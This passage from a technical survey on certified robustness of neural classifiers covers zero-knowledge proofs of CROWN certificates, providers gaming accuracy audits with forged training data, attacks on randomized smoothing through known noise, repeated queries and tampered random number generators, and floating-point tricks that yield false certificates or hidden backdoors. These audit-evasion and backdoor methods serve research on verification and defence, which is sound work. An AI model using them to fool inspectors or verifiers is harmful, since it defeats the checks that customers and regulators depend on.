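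The customer could still use randomized smoothing, but that would certify a vote over noisy copies of the input, not the classifier the provider runs. The provider could also show the weights to an auditor both sides trust. Zhong and colleagues consider cases where even this is difficult, such as when a hospital's model might reveal information about the patients in its training data.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that a network is robust on a given input without revealing its weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines such a proof as one in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The private information that makes the statement true is called the witness. Here the provider is the prover, the customer is the verifier, the weights are the witness,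 and the statement is that the network gives the same answer for every allowed change to the input.

The customer also needs to know which network the statement is about, so the provider publishes a commitment, a string of data computed from the weights and some random numbers. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the provider cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones. Without a commitment, a provider could prove something about a robust network and then answer customers with another one. Even with a commitment, the provider has to show that each answer comes from the committed network. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution, a separate zero-knowledge proof for every answer.

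These tools protect against a dishonest provider only if the provider's computing power is limited, because a provider with unlimited power could forge a proof. The certificate itself does not depend on this assumption. If the weights leak, the certificate is still true and the proof is still valid.

### How PANDA proves a CROWN certificate

PANDA, a system Zhong and colleagues published in August 2026, proves in this way that CROWN certified a network at a given input. The method has five steps.

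1. Provider and customer agree on the public facts: the input, the size of the allowed changes, the layout of the network and the claim about its output.
2. The provider runs CROWN privately, in whole-number arithmetic, and keeps every intermediate result, including each unit's range and its two enclosing lines.
3. The provider commits to the weights and to all of these results.
4. For each step of the calculation, the provider produces a small proof that the committed numbers fit together.
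5. The customer works out which proofs there should be, rejects the whole set if any is missing or superfluous, and accepts only if every one passes.

For the small network, the public facts would be the input (1, 0), the limit of 0.3, the layout with two hidden units and the claim that the margin does not fall below zero. The provider would commit to the weights, the range from 0.4 to 1.6 for each hidden unit, the lines, the formula 2x₁ − 1 and the bound of 0.4. The customer would learn that the bound is not negative, but not its value.

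Most of the small proofs concern matrix multiplication, which suits zero-knowledge methods well. Others use public tables, for instance to show that the provider correctly separated the positive weights from the negative ones, or that a rounding remainder lies in the right range. The lines are harder to handle because each must stay above or below the unit's output at infinitely many points.

For ReLU, the provider only has to prove that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the range and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. The upper line cannot dip below the function between those ends because ReLU bends only upwards. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, Zhong and colleagues show that it is enough to check the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The obvious version of this test would reveal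 whether those two points fall inside the range, which would leak information about the weights. They therefore use a slightly stricter test that has the same form in every case, and they prove that the lines CROWN chooses always pass it.

PANDA is fast because the provider does long computations, such as the search that choosing a good line can require, outside the proof and proves only that the result is valid.

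The largest networks in the experiments classify handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. For the versions with ReLU units, the provider needed an average of 226 seconds on one processor core to produce a proof, and the customer needed 9.6 seconds to check it. For the versions with S-shaped units, producing a proof took about 330 seconds and checking it took 14 seconds. PANDA produced a valid proof for every input that ordinary CROWN had certified. FairProof, the earlier system Zhong and colleagues compare it with, handles networks of about 100 parameters and could not complete a proof for even the smallest of the digit networks.

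Keeping the weights secret still takes much more computation. CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds on the large ReLU network, so adding the proof increases the provider's work about five-hundredfold. If the provider published the weights, the customer could run CROWN about twenty times faster than they could check the proof. Each proof also covers only one input. A Lipschitz constant applies to the whole network, so in principle a provider could prove it once and reuse the proof for every input, but PANDA does not do this. The scale is also small, at 2.9 million parameters compared with two billion in the largest Lipschitz network.

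Zhong and colleagues measured the current program, a simplified version whose proofs do not hide the weights, and they warn against using it for confidential models. They expect the full version to take only slightly longer. The proof covers a calculation rounded to whole numbers, and they have not shown that the rounding always errs on the safe side.

The customer has to reveal the input to the provider, which may be a problem if it is a medical record, for example. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, a system in which the two sides compute CROWN's bounds jointly, so that the provider never sees the input and the customer never sees the weights. It gives the same results as the ordinary calculation and takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. Its security proof assumes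 that both sides follow the protocol, so the system does not help a customer who suspects that the provider is lying about the certificate, which is the case PANDA addresses.

### Passing an audit with forged training data

Customers and regulators often want a figure for the whole model, such as its accuracy on a test set. A provider can also prove that figure in zero knowledge, by committing to the model and proving how many test inputs it gets right. Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a valid proof of this kind can give almost no information about how the model behaves in use.

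Luck and colleagues consider a dishonest provider that sees the test data before committing to a model. In their example, an insurance company saves money by denying claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The company adds every audit record to its training data with the correct answer. Around each record it places near copies, two for every feature, labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, in the normal way. The resulting tree answers every audit record correctly, but Luck and colleagues prove that it can approve a claim only if the claim is almost identical to one of those records.

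In Luck and colleagues' experiments on public datasets, models trained on forged data passed audits with over 99% accuracy, but in one case accuracy on fresh data from the same source fell below 30%. A proof of honest training would not have exposed these models, because the provider trained them honestly on the forged data. A standard statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data would not have exposed them either, since the provider can add copies of the audit records until the averages match. Luck and colleagues prove the attack for decision trees but have only preliminary experiments for neural networks. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly open to forged data, several because they allow a public test set.

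They did not attack certified accuracy, and their forged tree would score badly on it, because its answers change so close to the audit records. Certified accuracy rules out that particular trick, but a provider can get around the difficulty by leaving more room. Suppose that test inputs labelled A are always at least 2r away from those labelled B, and let the model compute

s(x) = r − (distance from x to the nearest test input labelled A),

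answering A if s(x) is positive and B otherwise. At every test input labelled A, s equals r. At every test input labelled B, it is −r or lower. A distance cannot change faster than the input moves, so s has Lipschitz constant 1, and the Lipschitz rule certifies every test input at radius r. Certified accuracy on the known test set is 100%. On fresh data the model answers B to everything that is not within r of a memorised input.

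Every certificate in this example is true, and a proof system such as PANDA would correctly accept it. The false impression comes from treating the test score as a forecast. A certificate for a customer's own input avoids this problem because it holds for that input however the provider chose the training data, though the certified answer may be wrong.

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is a matter of order. The provider commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the provider prove the score. Since the model can no longer adapt to the data, ordinary statistics apply. If the auditor draws n inputs, the chance that the error rate in the sample differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most

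2 exp(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.02, this is below 0.1%. An auditor who accepts an error rate of up to 7% in the sample can then be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. Using 40,000 inputs gives the same confidence for δ = 0.01.

The same bound works for certified accuracy, because each fresh input either is both correctly classified and certified or is not. At PANDA's speed for the large digit network, one processor core would take about 26 days to produce 10,000 proofs and more than a day to check them, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. The data can be used for only one audit, because the provider has then seen it and could train the next model on it. A random sample will also almost never contain the rare trigger of a hidden backdoor.

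If the weights are published, most of this is unnecessary, because anyone can collect test inputs that the provider has never seen and compute the certified accuracy on them directly.

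## Random noise that the attacker must not predict

The smoothing theorem describes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of a picture, but a deployed system counts only a finite number. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, point out that the certificate applies to the ideal classifier, while users get answers from a finite-sample estimate of it. Unlike the ideal classifier, the deployed one may give different answers to the same picture. For a picture exactly on the boundary between two classes, it returns either class with equal probability, however many votes it counts.

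The failure probability α applies to any input x that somebody fixes before the defender draws the noise:

P(the certificate at x is false) ≤ α.

The guarantee applies to each input separately. A single draw of noise may not work for all inputs at once, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can look for an input on which it fails. If α is 0.001 and the attacker tests a million inputs with the defender's noise, up to a thousand of them may receive false certificates on average, and the attacker can then submit one of those.

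### A base model built around known noise

An attacker who also builds the base model can do far more damage. Suppose a supplier knows the seed, and therefore all 100,000 noise vectors that the defender will add to a picture of a panda. The supplier builds a model that outputs "gibbon" for those 100,000 noisy pictures and "panda" for every other input.

Under fresh noise, the chance of hitting one of these isolated points is practically zero, so the true share for "panda" is almost exactly 1 and the smoothed classifier returns "panda". But the deployed program tests exactly the doctored points, counts 100,000 votes for "gibbon" and certifies that label with a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The theorem covers a base model written by an attacker, but the sampling step works only if the attacker finishes the model before the defender draws the noise.

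With an honest base model, the attacker has to find an input whose noisy copies mostly fall on the wrong side of the boundary. If the defender uses a single known noise vector, this is an ordinary attack on the base model at one known point, which is usually easy. If there are 100 vectors, the same small change has to fool the model at more than 50 points at once. As the list grows, the attack becomes more like attacking the smoothed classifier itself.

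A long enough list of noise vectors need not be secret if the base model was fixed before the list was drawn. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general procedure that uses noise drawn in advance to make a randomized classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness and certificates. A rough calculation gives a long enough list for ImageNet pictures. If a class has a true vote share of at least 0.75 at some picture, the chance that it fails to win a majority of n votes is at most exp(−n/8). There are 256 to the power 150,528 possible pictures. Multiplying the two numbers bounds the chance that the list fails for at least one picture with such a class, and the bound drops below 0.001 at about 6.7 million noise vectors.

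That is 67 times the usual number of runs. The protected distance also shrinks, because the true share must now stay above 0.75 instead of 0.5. For a picture with a share of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the distance falls from 1.16 to 0.83. This many runs would be impractical, but real networks may need far fewer vectors than the count implies, because neighbouring pictures get nearly the same votes.

### How long the noise has to stay unknown

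Fresh noise is much easier to keep secret than the model's weights. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights but not the random seed. Because the defender draws new noise for every query, the noise only has to stay secret until the input arrives. The defender could publish it afterwards so that anyone with the weights could recount the votes.

Publishing old noise is safe only if nobody can use it to predict new noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) explain in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that anyone who learns the internal state of a typical random number generator can compute all its later numbers. They add that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, relies on a generator whose designers weakened its cipher to make it faster. A careful defender would take a new seed from a cryptographic source for every query. A program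 that starts from the same seed every time, as researchers often arrange to make experiments repeatable, makes new noise predictable.

The assumption that the attacker cannot predict the noise matters even more in Zargarbashi and colleagues' single-run test, because an attacker who knew the one noise draw would know the exact point at which the test evaluates the model.

### Fixed noise in experiments

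Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined smoothing with fixed noise in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They reset the seed before every prediction, so every picture received the same noise vectors. They acknowledge that this voids the certificate if the attacker knows the seed, because the known vectors are no longer a valid random sample.

Lucas and colleagues tested fixed-noise and fresh-noise versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked both with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges a picture in the direction that most increases the model's error while keeping the total change within a limit. The two versions were about equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies or more. The original defence uses 100 copies for a prediction. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing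 resists attacks because it combines many runs, and that the unpredictability of the noise contributes little.

This is good evidence only if the attack used the fixed noise, and the paper is not quite clear about that. In describing the experiment, Lucas and colleagues say only that they implemented the attack as in the original 2019 work. In the discussion they write that the attacker knew the noise vectors, but a paragraph later they suggest studying how knowledge of a fixed seed affects an attacker as future work. Even if the attacker did know the vectors, Lucas and colleagues compared known fixed noise with unknown fresh noise, so they changed both whether the noise was fixed and whether the attacker knew it. A better attack might also benefit from knowing the seed even if this one did not.

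An attacker's own noise samples seem to be a good substitute for the defender's when the smoothed classifier votes over many samples. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports an attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the attacker estimates the best direction from their own noise. The attack grew stronger with more samples, but the improvement levelled off at about 128.

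The noise matters more with small samples. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence without a certificate, which adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. Under attack, the original version classified 88% of pictures correctly, while a version with one fixed noise pattern managed only 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and with three the difference disappeared.

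### Submitting the same input again

Fresh noise also creates a weakness that fixed noise doesn't have. An attacker whose input fails can simply send it again and hope for a luckier draw. If the system answers correctly with probability p on each try, it answers correctly N times in a row with probability

p^N.

For p = 0.999 and 1,000 tries, this is about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs neither the weights nor a clever search if tries are easy to repeat and a single success is useful, for example when trying to get one forbidden picture past a filter.

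To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues ran the base model on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, divided the results into groups and treated each group's majority result as one answer. With repeated tries, accuracy fell below that of the fixed-noise version at every group size they tested, including 100.

They took the plain majority, however, while the prediction program of Cohen and colleagues abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. The difference is large. Suppose a picture has two possible classes and the correct one has a true share of 0.6. With 100 votes and the usual α of 0.001, the program answers only if one class gets at least 67 votes.

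| Votes per answer | Rule | Chance of a wrong answer per try | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | plain majority | 1.7% | almost 100% |
| 100 | abstain without a clear lead | about 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | plain majority | below 1 in 10 billion | below 1 in 10 million |

Abstention makes repeated queries nearly useless to the attacker here, but with 100 votes the program also abstains about nine times out of ten. Using more votes solves both problems but requires more computation.

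Repeated queries also make a false certificate more likely, because α limits the chance only per query. Over 1,000 queries with α = 0.001, the guarantee allows a 63% chance of at least one false certificate, although the real rate may be much lower. The defender can reduce α to one in a million, which keeps the total chance over 1,000 queries to at most 0.001 and barely reduces the certified radius.

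Defenders can also raise the chance of a false certificate themselves if they keep adding noisy copies until a certificate comes out, computing the usual bound each time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The defender can then stop early on easy pictures without raising the error rate.

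A defender could also compute the noise from the input with a secret key, so that the same picture always gets the same noise. The defense would then depend on a long-lived secret again, and the attacker could still get new noise by changing one pixel by one intensity level.

Randomness does hinder some black-box attackers, though this protection comes with no proof. Maho and colleagues ran three such attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures, with up to 2,000 queries each. The attacks look for the boundary between two classes by repeatedly halving the distance between two pictures on opposite sides, and random answers near the boundary disrupt this search. Smaller votes therefore gave better protection, and the attacks needed changes at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. But small votes are also the most exposed to repeated tries, and an attacker with the weights can look for the boundary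 without querying the defender.

### Tampering with the random number generator

The attackers discussed so far either knew the noise or hoped for a lucky draw. Dahiya and colleagues considered an attacker who can change how the defender's computer generates the noise. This attacker leaves the base model, the input and the certification program unchanged.

They attacked PCG64, the default generator of the numerical library NumPy. It produces blocks of 64 random bits, which NumPy turns into bell-curve noise. The first eight bits select a slice of the bell curve, the ninth sets whether the number is positive or negative, and the other 55 fix its position within the slice. Their most effective covert attack changes only the ninth bit. Its strongest version makes every number positive, so the noise only brightens the picture and the program never tests how the base model behaves in other directions.

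They certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with 10,000 noisy copies each. Among pictures that got the same label with and without the attack, the strongest version of the attack more than doubled the certified radius for 18% and reduced it for 24%. In the worst case, the reported radius was 81 times the original. But that original radius was at most 0.01, because no radius can exceed about 0.8 with 10,000 copies and the noise level they used, 0.25. Doubling a radius from 0.4 to 0.8 could do more harm, because it would lead a user to trust an answer across a much wider range of changes.

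The 81-fold version is also easy to detect if someone tests for it. NIST publishes a set of tests for random number generators, and with a million bits per test, three of them detected every tampered generator. Those three became reliable only above 100,000 bits, though NIST's recommended minimum for them is 100. Dahiya and colleagues also checked directly whether 5,000 noise values follow a bell curve. This caught every version they tried it on except the mildest, an attack on the eight bits that select the slice. That attack overstated the radius by more than half for 7% of pictures.

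This is a failure of integrity that secrecy does not fix. The attacker doesn't need the weights, so a defender who hides them perfectly could still issue false certificates. Dahiya and colleagues argue that the threat is realistic because the US National Security Agency once weakened a random number generator that became part of an official standard.

They also warn that a cloud service could use a denoiser to remove a customer's noise from each picture and then add its own. If the service handles each noisy copy separately, the customer's certificate is still valid for the vote, because the denoiser and the new noise are then part of the base model, which may be any function, even a random one. A service that recognises which copies belong together is more dangerous, because it can coordinate its answers.

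### Choosing a classifier at random

Some defences keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Their guarantees hold even if the attacker knows every classifier and the probability of picking each one, as long as the attacker doesn't know which one the defender will pick.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single number as input. The correct answer at 0 is B, and the attacker may move the number by up to 1. One classifier answers A for everything below −0.5, and the other answers A for everything above 0.5. Moving to −1 fools the first classifier and moving to 1 fools the second, but no single move fools both. The attacker always wins if the defender always uses the same classifier, but wins only half the time if the defender chooses between them by tossing a coin after the attacker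 has moved. An attacker who can predict the toss still always wins.

The full example also contains inputs at −1 and 1, where the correct answer is A. The attacker can move these to 0, where both classifiers answer B. Half of all inputs start at 0, so under the best attack the error rate is 100% for either classifier alone and 75% for the coin toss. A classifier that always answered B would be wrong only 50% of the time, so the example explains how random choice can help but gives little reason to use it.

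An error rate under random choice is also much weaker than a certificate, because an attack still changes the answer at 0 some of the time. An attacker who can retry has a 75% chance of success after two tries and 99.9% after ten.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies people who adjust their own data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision. The operator publishes the classifiers and the probability of using each. The paper proves that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier. It also finds that the mixture stays robust when people pool their observations, while single classifiers do not. This is probably because pooled observations can reveal an unknown fixed classifier but add nothing new about a mixture that is already public.

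The theory behind these defences treats attack and defence as a game. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering an input, then for any single classifier, some mixture of two does better in the worst case. The attacker in that paper knows the exact mixture but does not randomize. Meunier and colleagues let the attacker randomize too, for instance by tossing a coin between −1 and 1 in the example. They proved that the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee, or approach as closely as desired, equals the highest the attacker can force, so neither side gains by learning the probabilities the other uses.

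Practical results have been less encouraging. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks that correctly classified 55% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained on adversarial examples. They noted that their method gives no certified accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then found that the attack used in the test was poorly suited to mixtures. That attack follows the average of the directions that would fool each network, which may fool none of them. In the one-number example, the pulls to the left and right cancel exactly, so an attack that starts at 0 never moves. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that targets the networks one after another, and under it the mixture did worse than the single network.

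A year later they worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), η₁ and η₂ are the error rates of the two classifiers under the best attack on each. The letter q stands for the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Random choice beats the better classifier only if q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best odds are then always even, and the error rate is

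(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2.

In the example by Meunier and colleagues, both error rates are 1 and q is 0.5, so the coin toss lowers the error rate to 0.75. If both error rates are 0.5 and q is 0.1, the coin toss lowers it only to 0.45. Real networks tend to have a small q, because a change that fools one often fools another. Under the formula, even the most favourable q leaves an error rate at least half that of the weaker classifier.

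Researchers can prove such an error rate for particular networks. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that takes a set of classifiers and a set of labelled inputs, and searches for a random attack that raises every classifier's average error to a chosen level. If the program proves that no such attack exists, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some choice of odds for drawing a classifier keeps the average error below that level, even when the attacker knows the odds. The problem is NP-hard, and they tested the program on two-class networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The proof covers only the average error over that fixed set of inputs, and only for an attacker who cannot predict which classifier will be drawn.

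## Rounding errors that make certificates false

The certificates described so far are theorems about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Its numbers are about a ten-millionth apart near 1 and 4 apart near 40 million, and the computer rounds every result to the nearest one. A certificate proved for the classifier in the theorem can therefore be false for the program that runs it.

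Suppose a program for the two-number classifier computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, adds 40 million, subtracts 40 million and then subtracts 5. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, so the certified radius at (2, 1) is still 1. The point (1.5, 0.2) is 0.94 away, and there 3x₁ + 4x₂ is 5.3, so the answer should be A. But the program rounds 40,000,005.3 to 40,000,004, gets −1 and answers B, while at (2, 1) it still answers A.

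In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's own run, as in this example, from rounding in the certifier's calculation of the radius.

### Radii that come out too large

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked the calculation of the radius. If the formula for a linear classifier rounds up, the program reports slightly more than the true distance to the boundary, and the certificate wrongly covers a thin shell of inputs. An attacker needs the model's weights and the ability to query the certifier to find one of those inputs. The search moves the input by the reported radius along the shortest path to the boundary, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values to find one that changes the model's answer without exceeding the radius. Some verifiers only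 accept or reject a radius that the user proposes. For those, Jin and colleagues first found a change that fools the network, then asked the verifier to certify the original input at that distance.

The program also has to compute the length of the change, and rounding can make the result too small. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes twice, first using the ordinary computed length and then using a guaranteed upper limit on the true length. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with the computed length and about 5% with the upper limit. On linear classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart, the highest success rates were 23% and 0.16%, respectively.

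Only the second count proves a certificate false, and they used only the first for neural networks. By that count, the attack succeeded on 2.6% of images against β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, and on 16% against a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that is exact in theory.

The violations are usually tiny. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and an attack succeeded with a change of length 333.6087764918924. An attacker who can make a change of that size can presumably make a slightly larger one, so an error in the last digit makes little practical difference.

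Jin and colleagues warn against simply subtracting a small safety margin from every radius, because the rounding error grows with the size of the values and the number of operations. In one of their linear classifiers the error reached about 1,000, although the radius itself was then above 10¹⁶. A margin proportional to the radius isn't safe either, because in the 40-million example the error depends on a constant that cancels out of the radius formula.

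### Weights that magnify rounding

Most certificates are pessimistic, and the slack can absorb small rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked an exact verifier, which has no such slack. They dimmed images until the verifier only just certified them, then looked for tiny changes that fooled the network. With 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the same network, they found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases. CROWN, which is pessimistic, certified none of the borderline digit images. But when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN issue false certificates too.

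Murray found the same pattern for Lipschitz certificates. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, so only rounding when the network runs could make a certificate false. For three honestly trained networks, the search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the radii people normally use.

Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and made the output layer subtract it. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, the search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. When Murray made the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, using 4 million instead of 1 million, the search found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%.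 Both counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples.

### Noisy copies that give away the original

The slack in a smoothing certificate offers no such protection, because the base model may be anything at all. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, produced a false certificate with a base model one line long. Its input is a single number x, and a is the constant 210/255. The model outputs 1 if

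(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. On paper the equation always holds. In floating-point arithmetic it is a rough test of whether x could be the result of adding something to a. When the program adds noise to a, rounding discards the last digits of the noise, and the sum passes the test. When it adds noise to 0, the noise keeps all its digits, and more than half of the results fail.

Voráček and Hein used σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. At a, every copy passed, and a simple bound on the vote share gave a certified radius of 1.26. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound would have given 1.9. At 0, which is 0.82 from a, 46% of the copies passed, so the smoothed classifier gives the other answer well inside the certified radius.

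The smoothing theorem covers a base model written by an attacker, and this example does not refute it. But the proof relies on two overlapping clouds of noise, in which any point that can come from one input can also come from the other, only with a different probability. Rounded noise does not overlap like that. For most brightness values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most 2/255 away that could not have produced at least 1% of the first value's noisy versions. One per cent is little for a single number, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. If half can be chosen this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most

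0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 0.0000002.

Because of rounding, a base model can treat the noisy samples around two neighbouring images almost independently, so the votes at one image reveal almost nothing about the other. The guarantee is therefore valid for any base classifier in real arithmetic, but not in the usual program, which uses floating-point numbers.

### Passing an inspection on a known test set

Voráček and Hein then built an image classifier from the same test. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and merged the ten classes into two, with 500 images in each. The base model compares every noisy copy with stored versions of these images. If the copy could have come from one of them, the model outputs that image's class. Otherwise it classifies the copy by its first brightness value alone.

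With σ = 1, the standard procedure certifies all 1,000 images at radius 3, a certified accuracy of 100%, but each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Changing each value by 1/255 breaks the match, and a large change to the first value then changes the result of the vote. The matching step needs only linear layers and ReLU units, so it could be built into a network with an ordinary architecture.

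A dishonest supplier who knows the test set could add this model to a normal network. The product would work as expected because the normal network would handle every input that doesn't match a stored image, and an inspector would measure excellent certified accuracy on the known images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions for it. Testing on new images would expose the supplier, as with the forged audits of private models. However, a provider can game those audits with true certificates, while the certificates here are false even for the images they cover.

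### A disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that the attack exploited chance instead of rounding. The attack apparently used a plain majority of the votes to decide whether a changed image got a new answer, without checking that the lead was statistically significant. It also tried many candidates per image, and with enough tries one will get a majority by chance.

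The original figures fit this explanation. The 21% came from votes over 100 noisy copies, and the rate fell below 5% with 10,000 copies. At a lower noise level, it fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. More copies reduce the effect of chance, but there is no obvious reason they would reduce rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's permitted failure probability.

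### Outward rounding and exact sampling

Outward rounding is the standard repair for certificates computed from bounds. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. One third, for example, becomes the interval from 0.33…33 to 0.33…34. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, Jin and colleagues' success rate on random linear classifiers dropped to zero by both counts.

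Smoothing needs a different fix, since nobody can bound the effect of rounding on an arbitrary base model. Voráček and Hein round each noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before the base model receives it. This removes the digits that reveal the original image, and the rounding step becomes part of the base model in the theorem. Only finitely many noisy values are now possible, so the program can compute their probabilities in advance to high precision and choose among them with a random 64-bit integer. This avoids generating bell-curve noise, which would introduce more rounding errors. The only remaining assumption is a source of unbiased random bits, so the method does not protect against a tampered random number generator.

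In the one-line example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82. The repair hardly changes the results for ordinary networks. In one test at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.2% with both procedures.

| Seconds per picture | Standard smoothing | Exact sampling, same noise for all pictures | Exact sampling, new noise for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
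| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

The repair adds almost no running time, but only if the program reuses its noise. Reuse is fine for measuring certified accuracy on a fixed test set, but it makes a deployed system vulnerable once an attacker learns the noise. Voráček and Hein attribute the slowness of fresh sampling to implementation, and a service could also generate the noise before queries arrive.

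The method suits images because their values are already multiples of 1/255. Inputs that can take any value need either more computation or a preliminary rounding step that slightly reduces the radius.

### Verifying the network that actually runs

A verifier that rounds its bounds outward may still miss the output of a deployed network, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Adding up 512 ones, then adding 2²⁴ and subtracting it again, gives 512. A 32-bit floating-point program that starts with 2²⁴, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts 2²⁴ gets 0, because each added 1 is rounded away. If the verifier uses the first order, its lower and upper bounds are both 512, which excludes the program's result.

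Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums of this kind in a digit classifier to switch on a backdoor. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another fell to 0.11% on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time instead of ten. All eight verifiers they tested caught the second backdoor but missed the first. The verifiers also missed a harder one based on the order of additions, although none of the tested set-ups triggered it. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to know the deployed system's precision, rounding rules and order of operations, at least if the problem is to stay manageable.

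Murray offers a partial solution for Lipschitz certificates. The new certifier calculates E, a limit on the combined rounding error at the original input and at any allowed change to it, and issues a certificate at radius ε only if

computed margin − L · ε − E > 0.

The error limit holds for any order of additions within the network's sums. On the untampered digit network, certified accuracy falls only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raises it to 27.52%. At the standard radii, the certifier rejects every image on the tampered networks, and it takes only milliseconds per image. It covers fully connected networks under standard rounding rules, but not specialised hardware. It certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so it cannot yet certify the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz networks, which rely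 on low precision.

Most other verifiers, including the current CROWN family, still assume real arithmetic throughout, according to Murray's survey. General software verifiers do model floating-point arithmetic, but when Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verdicts were correct in 11% of cases on average and wrong in 3%. The organisers of the field's annual contest, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), propose stricter soundness tests and eventually want verifiers to supply proofs. In smoothing research too, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) explicitly makes no claim of soundness against floating-point attacks.

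### Hiding the weights or correcting the arithmetic

Keeping the weights secret would hinder attacks like that of Jin and colleagues, which require the weights for their search. But the certificate would still be false, and secrecy would help little because the errors in honestly trained networks are mostly tiny.

The large errors come from suppliers who choose the weights and so already know them. Keeping the weights secret helps these suppliers, because an inspector with the weights can see that a network adds a million and subtracts it again, but a customer who can only send queries has little chance of noticing.

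Correcting the arithmetic fixes both cases, and knowing the weights then again doesn't help anyone break the certificate. With smoothing, customers can make the correction without seeing the weights, by rounding the noisy copies before sending them to the model. With certificates computed from the weights, whoever does the corrected calculation needs the weights and an accurate description of the deployed network's arithmetic.

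## Defences whose guarantee needs a hidden key or a hidden model

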